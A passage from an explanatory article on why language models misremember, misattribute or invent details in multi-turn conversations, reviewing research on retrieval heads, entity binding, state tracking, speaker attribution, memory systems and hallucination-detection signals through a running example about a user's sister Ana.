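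The mediator's success also undermines part of Liu and colleagues' theory, the claim that users leave out information that no model, however large, can recover. In this benchmark, the user has revealed every piece of the request by the end, but the assistant fails to put the pieces together. The mediator could reconstruct much of the request from the transcript with a few general rules.

The experiment also does not show that misread intentions matter more than carry-over. One of the mediator's published rules is to take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". The assistant then works from the rewritten request without its own earlier attempts, so the wrong guesses are no longer in its context. Someone who blamed carry-over would recommend the same change. The two explanations are compatible, since a misread intention can cause the first error and the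 presence of that error in the context can make it persist.

The variation between runs gives some support to this combined account. Liu and colleagues ran every task five times. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between a task's best and worst runs averaged about 11 points when the request came all at once and 44 points when it came in pieces. The mediator reduced the 44-point gap to 30. Results should vary more when the request comes in pieces if an early guess depends partly on chance and later turns build on it.

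The simulated users in these tests were also unusually passive. They added the next piece of the request without correcting the model's wrong assumptions. A user who replied "I never said thriller" would give the model the second chance that helped in the Arizona experiment, so the drop is probably smaller for people who read the replies carefully and object.

### When a longer conversation helps

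Some studies found fewer errors when the model had a conversation history. *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts designed to make it invent things, some with earlier conversation and some without. Three cognitive science students labelled the 608 responses and found unsupported or misleading content in 59% of them. The share was lower for prompts with a history, most clearly when the question rested on a false assumption or went beyond the model's knowledge.

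This small study tested one small, old model, and it suggests only that context may reduce some forms of the problem. It also doesn't describe what the histories contained. If they included the missing fact or exposed the false assumption, the result would agree with the KnowMT-Bench results for corrected histories. Histories full of the model's own mistakes could have had the opposite effect.

Over a few turns, the content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length. Extra turns tend to reduce errors when they add correct facts, narrow the task or give the model a reason to recheck its evidence. They tend to increase errors when they contain a false statement about the topic, or when each question asks for more obscure details than the last. Length is a separate problem in very long conversations. In the PrefEval tests, models often failed to act on a preference from 300 turns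 earlier, even without a false statement in between.

Searching for evidence at every turn can keep earlier turns from lowering a model's accuracy. In KnowMT-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score in conversation rose from 17.7% to 41.0% when the system searched before each answer, using only the current question as the query. This was marginally above the 40.8% it reached with search and no conversation. When the system used the whole conversation as the query, the score was 37.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer query brings noise from the history into the search.

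Cleaning up the history without looking anything up was less effective. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, either summarised the earlier conversation or selected the relevant parts before it answered the last question. Both methods raised its factual score from 22.1% to 24.1%, but its hallucination score also rose, from 3.1% to 3.3% with the summary and 3.2% with the selection. A model that hasn't recognised its earlier mistake may repeat it in the summary, so a user who starts a new chat is probably better off copying over their own messages than a summary by the model.

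## How a model keeps track of what was said

Copying the user's own messages into a new chat gives the model an accurate record, but the model still has to use it correctly. The message about Ana read, "I love horror, but my sister Ana can't stand it. We both liked *Arrival*. What can we watch together?" To write that Ana dislikes horror, a model has to find the remark, work out that "I" means the user, match each taste to the right person, and apply anything the user said later. It also has to rely on the conversation where its training favors a different answer.

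| What the model has to do | What the reply might contain if that fails |
|---|---|
| Find the remark | "Since you both enjoy thrillers" |
| Keep each taste with the right person | "Since Ana loves horror" |
| Apply later changes | "Since Ana can't stand horror", after the user has written that Ana now likes it |
| Let the conversation outweigh training | "Since you want something under two hours" |
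| Keep track of who said what | "As you said, Ana loves horror", when only the model had said so |

Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the model revises layer by layer. A layer typically contains dozens of attention heads, each of which retrieves information from earlier tokens in its own way. The layer also contains a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and seems to hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. Researchers change some of the numbers in the internal states while the model runs and see how the answer changes. They need the model's weights to do this, so most of the evidence comes from open models, tested on short, artificial texts.

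### Finding the remark

Models rely heavily on a small share of their attention heads to find earlier words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, located these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about that sentence. One hidden sentence said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

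As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if two things are true: the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence, and the model is writing that same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and *g*<sub>h</sub> the set that head *h* copies, the head's retrieval score is

|*g*<sub>h</sub> ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, averaging each head's score over about 600 tests per model with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half to three quarters never copied anything.

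With the 50 highest-scoring heads switched off, every model scored below 50% on the test, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With some retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them off, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Even with every head working, models sometimes answered from the wrong passage, and in those cases the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When a model invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, which carries little information.

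All three failures could affect the reply about Ana. A model that retrieves nothing may make up a shared taste for thrillers. One that attends to the wrong sentence may use only the remark about *Arrival*. One that retrieves "Ana" and "horror" but loses "can't stand" has to supply a verb, and "loves" is a likely choice. The false claim that Ana loves horror can come from incomplete retrieval as well as from a mix-up between two people, and a reader can't tell which from the reply's wording.

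The score counts only exact copying, a limitation that matters for conversation. The user wrote that Ana "can't stand it", so the model has to connect "it" to "horror" in the previous clause, and copying Ana's clause word for word wouldn't do that. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Wu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B questions about recent news articles, whose contents it could not have learned in training. Switching off retrieval heads lowered the model's score on these questions by up to 23.1%, while switching off other heads made no significant difference.

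A model still needs these heads when it reasons in writing before answering. Without them, Mistral did much worse when it reasoned step by step, because it had to refer back to the question and kept missing important details. It did about as well as before when it answered directly from parametric knowledge.

Chat training seems to leave the retrieval heads largely unchanged. The heads' scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with their scores in versions trained further from it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same score to identify retrieval heads, to improve how models handle long texts. But the models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has published a similar test of the largest current ones.

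### Keeping each taste with the right person

The sentence about Ana mentions two people who disagree about one genre, so after finding it the model must still work out which opinion belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied a simpler case of this matching, called binding, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model gives each name and its country a matching tag, roughly "first pair" or "second pair", and answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

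In this account, the tag is a list of numbers added to the word's ordinary representation. For country *a* in pair *k*, the internal state is

*Γ*(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the tag. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added that difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags without changing the countries. They also did the same for the names. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B then gave the answer that was right according to the text.

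| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of tags made the model swap the two people's countries. The last row, where both sets were swapped, is the most convincing because the second swap undid the first, whereas two disruptions would normally do more damage than one. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. If the user's and Ana's tags were swapped this way, the model would report that Ana loves horror and the user can't stand it.

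Tags can also be too similar. When the researchers moved one tag close to the other in the smaller LLaMA 13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two options.

These experiments used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. The researchers found that models use three kinds of information to retrieve an item, and separated these by moving an internal state from one text to another.

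Suppose the first text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers take the model's internal state at the end of the second question and put it in the same place in the first. The model's new answer to the first question then depends on what that state contained:

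- "Jam" means that it contained a position, the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, which the model looked up in the first text.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 pairs but poorly in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. When it misled the model there, the wrong answer tended to come from a neighbouring pair. The other two kinds of information were more precise and often corrected the error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this by giving each pair *i* in the list a score:

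*Y*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> *N*(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, *σ*²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> **1**(*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>) + *w*<sub>ref</sub> **1**(*i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>)

The first term is a bell curve centred on the remembered position *i*<sub>P</sub>, and its width *σ* is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two terms add weight only to the pair that contains the name (*i*<sub>L</sub>) or the pair that the pointer picks out (*i*<sub>R</sub>). With all three terms, the formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1 to a small Gemma model's answers. Using position alone gave 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every pair as equally likely.

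A message about two people has no middle, so position should work well for Ana. If the user had described the tastes of 20 friends, a model would be more likely to attribute one friend's dislike to the next friend on the list. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between pairs, about 10,000 tokens in all, looking up the name became less effective and the model relied more on position, which was by then almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair. They suggest this may explain why models often miss facts in the middle of a long text. However, the filler mentioned no other people or preferences, and a real conversation would mention many.

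One sentence can also require two facts at the same point. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks," in which Bob prepares drinks. Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and even the large Qwen3-235B struggled with questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly.

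To see why the older models had trouble, Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. They trained probes, simple programs that read a particular fact from a model's internal state. While the model was processing one character's description, the probes could read that character's trait almost perfectly and usually the previous character's as well. The model stored the two traits in separate slots. It used the previous character's slot to answer who came after whom, or whether two neighbours had opposite traits, but not to answer which character was tall, even though the slot contained the answer.

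The user's sentence about Ana is easier because each person has their own verb and object. "I love, and Ana hates, horror" would be more like the difficult example. Even if a probe finds Ana's dislike inside a model, the model may not use it in the reply.

### Applying later changes

The original message contains no changes, but a later one might say that Ana has started to enjoy horror. The standard test of whether a model can track such changes comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). The model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to 12 changes that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. It then has to list what a box contains.

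The test was a response to a flaw in earlier evidence. A previous study had read the states of objects from models' internal representations with about 75% accuracy, but in most cases either the object had never changed or an instruction to empty the container revealed the answer. On the remaining cases, accuracy was 3.1%. Tests of conversational memory have the same weakness if the user's preferences never change, because a model can pass by repeating the first thing it was told.

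GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models did almost exactly that. They did well on boxes that hadn't changed and badly on those that had. Only GPT-3.5 could track changes to some extent. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. The GPT-3.5 versions had been trained on a lot of code, which Kim and Schuster thought might help because code requires keeping track of variables.

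Those results are now dated. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) dispute that entity tracking needs a large model or special training on code. They replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. They gave the same stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one.

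People answered 75.3% of the open questions correctly, falling from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they were given. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level. A model can fail to write the correct answer even when it gives that answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A Pythia model with only 410 million weights matched people when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers, but the Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to write an answer, because they had not been trained to answer questions. In the OLMo 2 models, such training improved the accuracy of written answers by up to 52 percentage points but didn't improve performance on the probability test.

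Kim and Schuster's test is harder than Drożdż and Heilbron's. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where one object ended up, which a reader can often answer from the object's last move. Kim and Schuster ask for everything in a box, so the model has to combine the original contents with every later change. "Does Ana like horror now?" resembles the story question, while "What can we watch together?" is more like the box question, because every remark about either person's taste may matter.

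Good answers also don't show that a model keeps an up-to-date record as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. If the model updated its record of every object as it read, a probe should find each object's location in the model's internal state at the end of the text. In CodeLlama, that probe was right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where chance was about 12%. A probe for the contents of only the box in the question was right almost 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only when it reaches the question, and to combine the changes all at once instead of in order.

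They also found that the models use a shortcut to handle removal. An instruction to take a jar out of Box 2 puts a "removed" tag on the jar, and that tag makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box. The shortcut works in the original test because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote new tests in which it should fail, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

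| New test | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held one, then asks about the box with the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two tests. This is good evidence that the tag caused many of those failures. Erasing it worked less well in the third test, where the model also has to apply two changes in the right order.

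The test with two pills is the closest to a conversation about tastes. Suppose the user and Ana both like science fiction, and the user later writes that Ana no longer likes it. A model using the same shortcut might stop recommending science fiction to the user too. Nobody has tested this with people and preferences. The larger model scored better, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models get larger. Current models can also write down each person's tastes while reasoning, which gives them a short, recent list to use. Tang and colleagues think this is why written reasoning helps, since the tags that connect an object to its box grow weaker as the text gets longer.

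### When training pulls the other way

A model can find the right passage and still write something that doesn't match it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 7B, using answers and summaries that people had checked against the source text. It considered only cases in which the source was accurate and relevant, so a bad source could not explain the mismatches.

They measured how strongly the context and the model's parametric knowledge influenced each word it wrote. To measure the context's influence, they took the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attended to most and calculated how similar those tokens were in meaning to the new word. To measure the influence of parametric knowledge, they compared the model's next-word prediction just before and after each feed-forward block. A large shift suggested that the block had added a lot of knowledge from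 training.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward blocks had more influence in the hallucinated responses. The heads had often attended to the right words, and the more common problem was that the model lost the information while writing. Checking whether a model attended to the remark about Ana is therefore not enough, because it may have done so and still written something else.

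To test for cause and effect, Sun and colleagues disturbed the heads that copy information and, separately, strengthened the later feed-forward blocks. Each change made the model less likely to produce the faithful responses, and had a much larger effect than the same change to other heads or blocks. Giving more weight to the copying heads and less to the feed-forward blocks reduced hallucination somewhat, according to GPT-4o as judge.

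The two scores are useful but far from decisive. A detector can be measured by the chance that it rates a random hallucinated response as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where guessing gives 50%. On the main dataset, the best version of the researchers' detector reached 75% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 73% for the best existing method. Its performance may be limited partly because the second score counts any shift in the prediction as parametric knowledge, even one that only corrects the grammar. The researchers describe both scores as approximate.

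This particular Ana doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has no stored facts about her that could compete with the user's message. A general expectation about how such conversations go could still compete with it. People who ask for a film often mention how much time they have, so "under two hours" is a natural phrase in a recommendation whether or not the user wrote it. That would explain the invented time limit better than a failure of memory, since the user never mentioned one. But Sun and colleagues studied responses to documents, and nobody has shown that the same feed-forward blocks add invented requests in a chat.

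### Who said what

The word "I" in "I love horror" could refer to anyone. The model can identify the speaker only from the label that the chat template puts at the start of the message. The words themselves have no labels, so the model has to carry the speaker's identity forward from the start of the message.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 25 open models keep track of who wrote a message. They put the same text in a message labelled as the model's, the user's or the system's, so that any difference in the model's response had to come from the label. In 13 models, the internal state clearly distinguished the model's own messages from the others. When asked who had written the message, only seven models, all among those 13, could reliably recognise their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of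 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

The mark works much like the tags that bind a name to a country. Li and colleagues describe it as an offset added to the representation of the content. In six of the models, the researchers replaced a small part of the internal state of the model's own message with the matching part from a user message. The models then almost never identified the message as their own. The reverse change made them identify user messages as their own, though the effect was weak in some models. Neither change affected their ability to repeat a number from the message, so a model can recall a message's content but attribute it to the wrong speaker.

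The same changes also affected the models' behaviour when nobody asked who had written a message. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. If the model had written that message, it should let the user guess, and if the user had written it, the model should guess. In the models that could play the game properly, changing the mark shifted which role they took.

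These models are recent, but the messages were short and the results depend on the set-up. In the main version, the message opened the conversation, which is an unusual place for an assistant's reply. When the message answered a user's request, two models outside the original seven, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also recognised their own. Poor results suggest that some models have little basis for answering when a user asks, "Did I say that, or did you?", but they don't mean that those models mix up speakers all the time.

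Who made each statement matters most one turn after the faulty reply about Ana, when the history contains both the user's statement and the model's contradictory one. If the model keeps the content of its own statement but loses the speaker label, it may treat both statements as the user's and conclude that Ana has changed her mind.

Models seem to organise what was said by current speaker and other speaker, rather than by user and assistant. When Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and assistant take turns describing characters, Qwen3-32B organised the information by whether the current speaker or the other one had introduced each character. The same slot could therefore hold the user's earlier characters during a user turn and the assistant's during an assistant turn. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar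 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much larger commercial model, so the pattern is probably not limited to small open ones.

A model may also be playing a role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal features when it answered as the assistant, played an assigned character and wrote dialogue for a character in a story. The assigned character kept the assistant's core features, while the story character did not. The assistant could also drift into a kind of role-play without being instructed to. The label "assistant" therefore doesn't fully determine who the model is speaking as, which could affect how a claim like "I loved that film too" should be interpreted.

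*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changes only the role label around a passage and finds that the label affects whether models openly point out an error. A model that repeats its own false claim about Ana may therefore be able to recognise the claim as false when it appears under a different label.

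## What the errors reveal about context tracking

If a reply wrongly says that Ana loves horror, the model may have missed the user's remark, matched it to the wrong person, or handled it correctly and still written something else. The reply looks the same in each case. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can sometimes tell these failures apart. Most people see only the replies, but they can still learn a good deal by changing one part of the conversation and comparing the new reply with the original.

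### Four tests for a wrong reply

Each test should start from a copy of the conversation that stops just before the faulty reply. Otherwise the context already contains the claim that Ana loves horror, and the model may repeat it. Models also sample tokens partly at random, so each version needs more than one run.

| Test | Change to the conversation | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact | Replace the request for a film with "Does Ana like horror?" | A right answer means the model can find the remark and match it to Ana |
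| Restate the fact | Add "Ana can't stand horror" just before the request | If the error disappears, the model can use the fact but wasn't getting it from the original remark |
| Exchange the names | Write "Ana loves horror, but I can't stand it" | If the model now says that the user loves horror, it is giving each taste to the wrong person |
| Look for a fact that the reply states and then ignores | None | "Ana can't stand horror, so try *The Shining*" means that recall worked but didn't guide the advice |

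The test needs both the original and the exchanged version. "Ana loves horror" is true in the exchanged version, so a model that always attributes the enthusiasm to the named person would pass that version and fail the original. The binding experiments made a similar exchange inside a model by swapping the tags that link names to facts.

Restating the fact is less informative here than in a long conversation, because the original remark is close to the request. The restatement also changes the user's "can't stand it" to "can't stand horror", so an improvement might only mean that the pronoun caused the error.

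The user never mentioned a length, so there is no remark to restate for the invented two-hour limit, but the user can still ask the model directly, "Did I say how long the film should be?" If the model answers no, the limit probably came from something other than a misreading, such as the usual pattern of film requests. For *The Quiet Orbit*, a useful control is to ask for a Villeneuve film without any earlier conversation, much as KnowMT-Bench asked its questions both alone and after earlier turns.

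PrefEval's reminder falls between the first two tests because it told the model to consult the conversation without repeating the preference. After 300 turns, it still worked for o1-preview, so that model could find the preference but usually hadn't applied it unprompted. The reminder didn't help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have been unable to find the preference or may have needed a more specific prompt. Restating the preference would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The reminder also led some models to make up preferences, so a test can itself introduce errors.

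### Facts a model can recall but doesn't use

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) asked models directly about 1,000 preferences of 50 imaginary users. For each preference, they wrote a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and a request that the answer should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. The request didn't mention the preference, and the model handled it in a separate session. Without any conversation to draw on, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so guessing can't explain high scores.

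When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. When the preferences were side details, for instance in an email the user wanted polished, recall fell to 37.2% for GPT-4o and 56.1% for Gemini. The user in the film example stated Ana's dislike outright, so a model like these would very probably recall it if asked directly but could still recommend a horror film.

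Feng and colleagues then used restatement to find out why recalled preferences went unused. They took 722 such cases from Mem0 running with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 is a system that extracts facts from old conversations and fetches the relevant ones later. They first gave the model the original passage along with the request. If that failed, they gave it the preference in one plain sentence.

| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Passage was enough | Needed the plain sentence | Neither helped |
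|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Mentioned as a side detail | 168 | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| All | 722 | 31% | 53% | 16% |

A memory system runs a new search for each message, so a question about allergies can retrieve the allergy when a question about picnics doesn't. This can explain why the passage helped even though the system had already answered the direct question correctly. That answer doesn't show that the fact was in the context when the model wrote the faulty reply. In an ordinary chat that still fits in the context window, the fact is available for both replies.

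Feng and colleagues call the largest group failures of comprehension. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a plain sentence next to the request also signals that the preference matters, which could help even a model that had understood the passage. The last column is the clearest case of a model failing to use a fact stated directly in its context.

A developer with access to the system's logs can check what the model received. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of long-running conversations with fictional characters, did this for 100 failed replies. The model had received the relevant fact in 64 of them but not in the other 36. The sample concentrated on failures to use a memory, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. A memory system can also store a fact wrongly or fail to update it, so *HaluMem* (2025) tests storing, updating and answering separately.

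### Invention with the answer in the context

A model can also invent an answer when the correct one is in its context. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, 2026) examines this with the 500 questions of LongMemEval, a test of how well assistants remember earlier sessions with a user. It sorts memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators labelled all 500 questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

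When a model reports that it couldn't find the information, the error is an omission, which is an abstention and not a hallucination. Confabulations, by contrast, occurred even when the correct answer was already in the context. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better search can reduce omissions but will not fix confabulation, which they attribute to unfaithful generation.

Their system, which used a single model, Qwen3-32B, answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, about the same as a commercial memory system built on GPT-3.5. A more accurate system may well avoid some of these errors.

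Results from a much stronger system partly support their conclusion. *ETAMem* (2026) reports 83.0% correct answers on LongMemEval. The system answered 14.8% of the questions wrongly despite having retrieved the evidence, and another 2.2% wrongly with some or all of the evidence missing. Better search had already removed most of the errors caused by missing evidence. On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, the same system answered 6.1% of questions wrongly with the evidence and 9.3% wrongly without all of it, so which kind of error is more common depends on the test.

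A model can have the evidence at hand and still answer wrongly without inventing anything. When the evidence had been retrieved, *ETAMem*'s error rate was 4.3% on facts the user had stated in a single session, but 21.1% on questions about times and dates, where a model can read every message correctly and still miscalculate.

A model may also fail to find an answer that is in its context. In the retrieval-head experiments, some models answered from the wrong passage even though the right one was in the text. Some of the errors that Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya attribute to generation could therefore be failures to find the answer in the loaded context. Giving the model only the relevant sentence would help separate the two.

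### Failures in a deployed chatbot

These tests use questions that researchers wrote. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses failures in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot to identify six recurring problems that depend on earlier turns. A language model then helped label a separate sample of 1,875 conversations.

Of these, 1,354 contained a substantial problem. In 643 of the 1,354 (47.5%), the problem was one of the six. The other 711 mainly involved hallucinated or unsupported claims, tool failures, missing or cut-off answers, lack of expertise, and safety or refusal problems. The sample came from conversations that an earlier filter had marked as probably faulty, so these figures don't measure how often the chatbot failed overall.

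The audit also can't show how often invention and misstatement occur together, because the labeller recorded only the most serious failure in each conversation. A reply that misquoted the user and invented a film would count once. The groups overlap too, since "Ana loves horror" is both a hallucination and a failure to track the conversation.

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark of 209 artificial tasks from the six problems. The table lists the problems from most to least common in the audit, with the weighted share of requirements that the two strongest models met.

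| Problem | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise execution | Follow dozens of accumulated and revised instructions | 86.2% | 79.5% |
| Reference resolution | Work out what "it" refers to, many turns back | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| Action suppression | Hold off until the user's conditions for acting are met | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| Constraint memory | Apply a detail that the user mentioned once in passing | 71.2% | 48.9% |
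| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest version of each changed value | 84.9% | 90.0% |
| Object localization | Pick out items by several properties at once | 90.7% | 95.2% |

Object localization is the problem most similar to the exchange of names. In one task, the prompt describes ten plants by type, place and symptoms, and the model has to write care notes for the right ones. Object localization was the rarest of the six problems in the audit and the one these two models handled best. Strong models seem to mix up who or what has which property less often than they overlook a passing remark, though the tasks differ too much in difficulty for a strict comparison.

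One of the constraint-memory tasks shows that a model can recall a fact but use only part of it. The user complains of cat hair on the couch and, 43 turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home, suggesting lilies and roses. Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. A different model could produce the same list because it fails to recall the cat or because it lacks information about which flowers are dangerous. Asking "Do I have a pet?" and "Are tulips safe for cats?" separately would help distinguish these causes.

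Ye and colleagues also compared histories with and without the model's earlier replies. Including the replies helped the model retain the detail mentioned in passing. Removing them reduced errors about values that had changed, because old replies kept outdated values in the context. For example, after several price changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in long data-analysis sessions, where failures to recall information were less common than errors carried over from earlier steps or errors in choosing which version of the data to use.

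### Whether the two kinds of error have different causes

A simple theory is that models invent things when they lack information and misstate the context when they mishandle information they have. If so, the two errors might have different warning signs. A model's answers should vary between attempts when it lacks a fact, but it may give the same wrong answer every time when it misreads a passage.

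Semantic entropy measures that variation. It groups several answers to one question by meaning and calculates

*U* = −Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(*C*<sub>*m*</sub>) log *P*(*C*<sub>*m*</sub>)

where *P*(*C*<sub>*m*</sub>) is the probability of the group of answers with meaning *m*. If a model names ten different, equally likely Villeneuve films in ten attempts, *U* is log 10, or about 2.3. If it says ten times that Ana loves horror, *U* is zero, although the statement is false.

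*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared such signals on six small open models. It tested extrinsic hallucination with questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that don't exist, and intrinsic hallucination with passages that lacked the answer, contradicted themselves or contradicted well-known facts. Semantic entropy was the best signal in the extrinsic tests but a poor one in the intrinsic tests.

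Methods based on attention did better on the intrinsic group. RAUQ, the method they adapted, gives each token *t* a confidence

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *α* *p*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − *α*) *a*<sub>*t*</sub> *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability the model gave the token, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is an attention weight, *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the confidence in the previous token, and *α* sets the balance. In the original method, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues replaced it with the average attention to the whole input, reasoning that a model which neglects the supplied text is probably relying on something else.

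For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers about self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy scored a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The version of RAUQ that uses attention to the input reached 72%, compared with 71% for the original version, so attention to the passage added almost nothing in this test. The result doesn't show that low attention to the passage caused the errors.

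Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the same kind of score for five signals, averaged over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability measures what share of a token's likely alternatives would contradict the claim, and AttentionScore is computed from the model's attention weights.

| Signal | Faithfulness to a supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Things that don't exist |
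|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 42% | 68% | 54% | 58% |
| RAUQ, original version | 44% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| AttentionScore | 69% | 59% | 47% | 72% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 61% | 72% | 62% | 73% |
| Length of the reply | 69% | 61% | 49% | 70% |

Semantic entropy again did badly when the model had to be faithful to a text. RAUQ also fell below chance there, although it scored 71% in *The Map of Misbelief*. But the tasks differed. Agnimo and colleagues used ordinary summaries and answers, while Hajji and colleagues used passages with deliberate flaws. Word count did as well as AttentionScore on faithfulness, partly because longer replies have more room for mistakes. For Llama 2 13B, the share of replies with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

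A fairer test of the theory compares both types of error on the same task. The replies about supplied texts had separate labels for claims that contradicted the text and claims with no basis in it. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked their measures by how well they detected each type, the two rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93 for the three models. The large differences in the table may therefore come from the tasks more than from the types of error. This isn't settled, because the rankings tended to reverse when the researchers scored replies by how much of each reply was faulty and tested how well each measure identified the worst ones.

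The same labels show how often the two types occurred together in a reply. Each model wrote 1,959 replies, and the last column gives the overlap expected if the types were independent.

| Model | Contradiction | No basis in the text | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 603 | 849 | 245 | 261 |
| Llama 2 13B | 616 | 858 | 364 | 270 |
| Mistral 7B | 709 | 915 | 316 | 331 |

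Only Llama 2 13B combined the two errors more often than chance would predict. This link is much weaker than the one in Meituan's recommendations, and it gives little support to the idea that one underlying failure produces both errors. But the counts pool summaries, answers and descriptions of data, and differences between those tasks could hide a link or make one appear where there is none.

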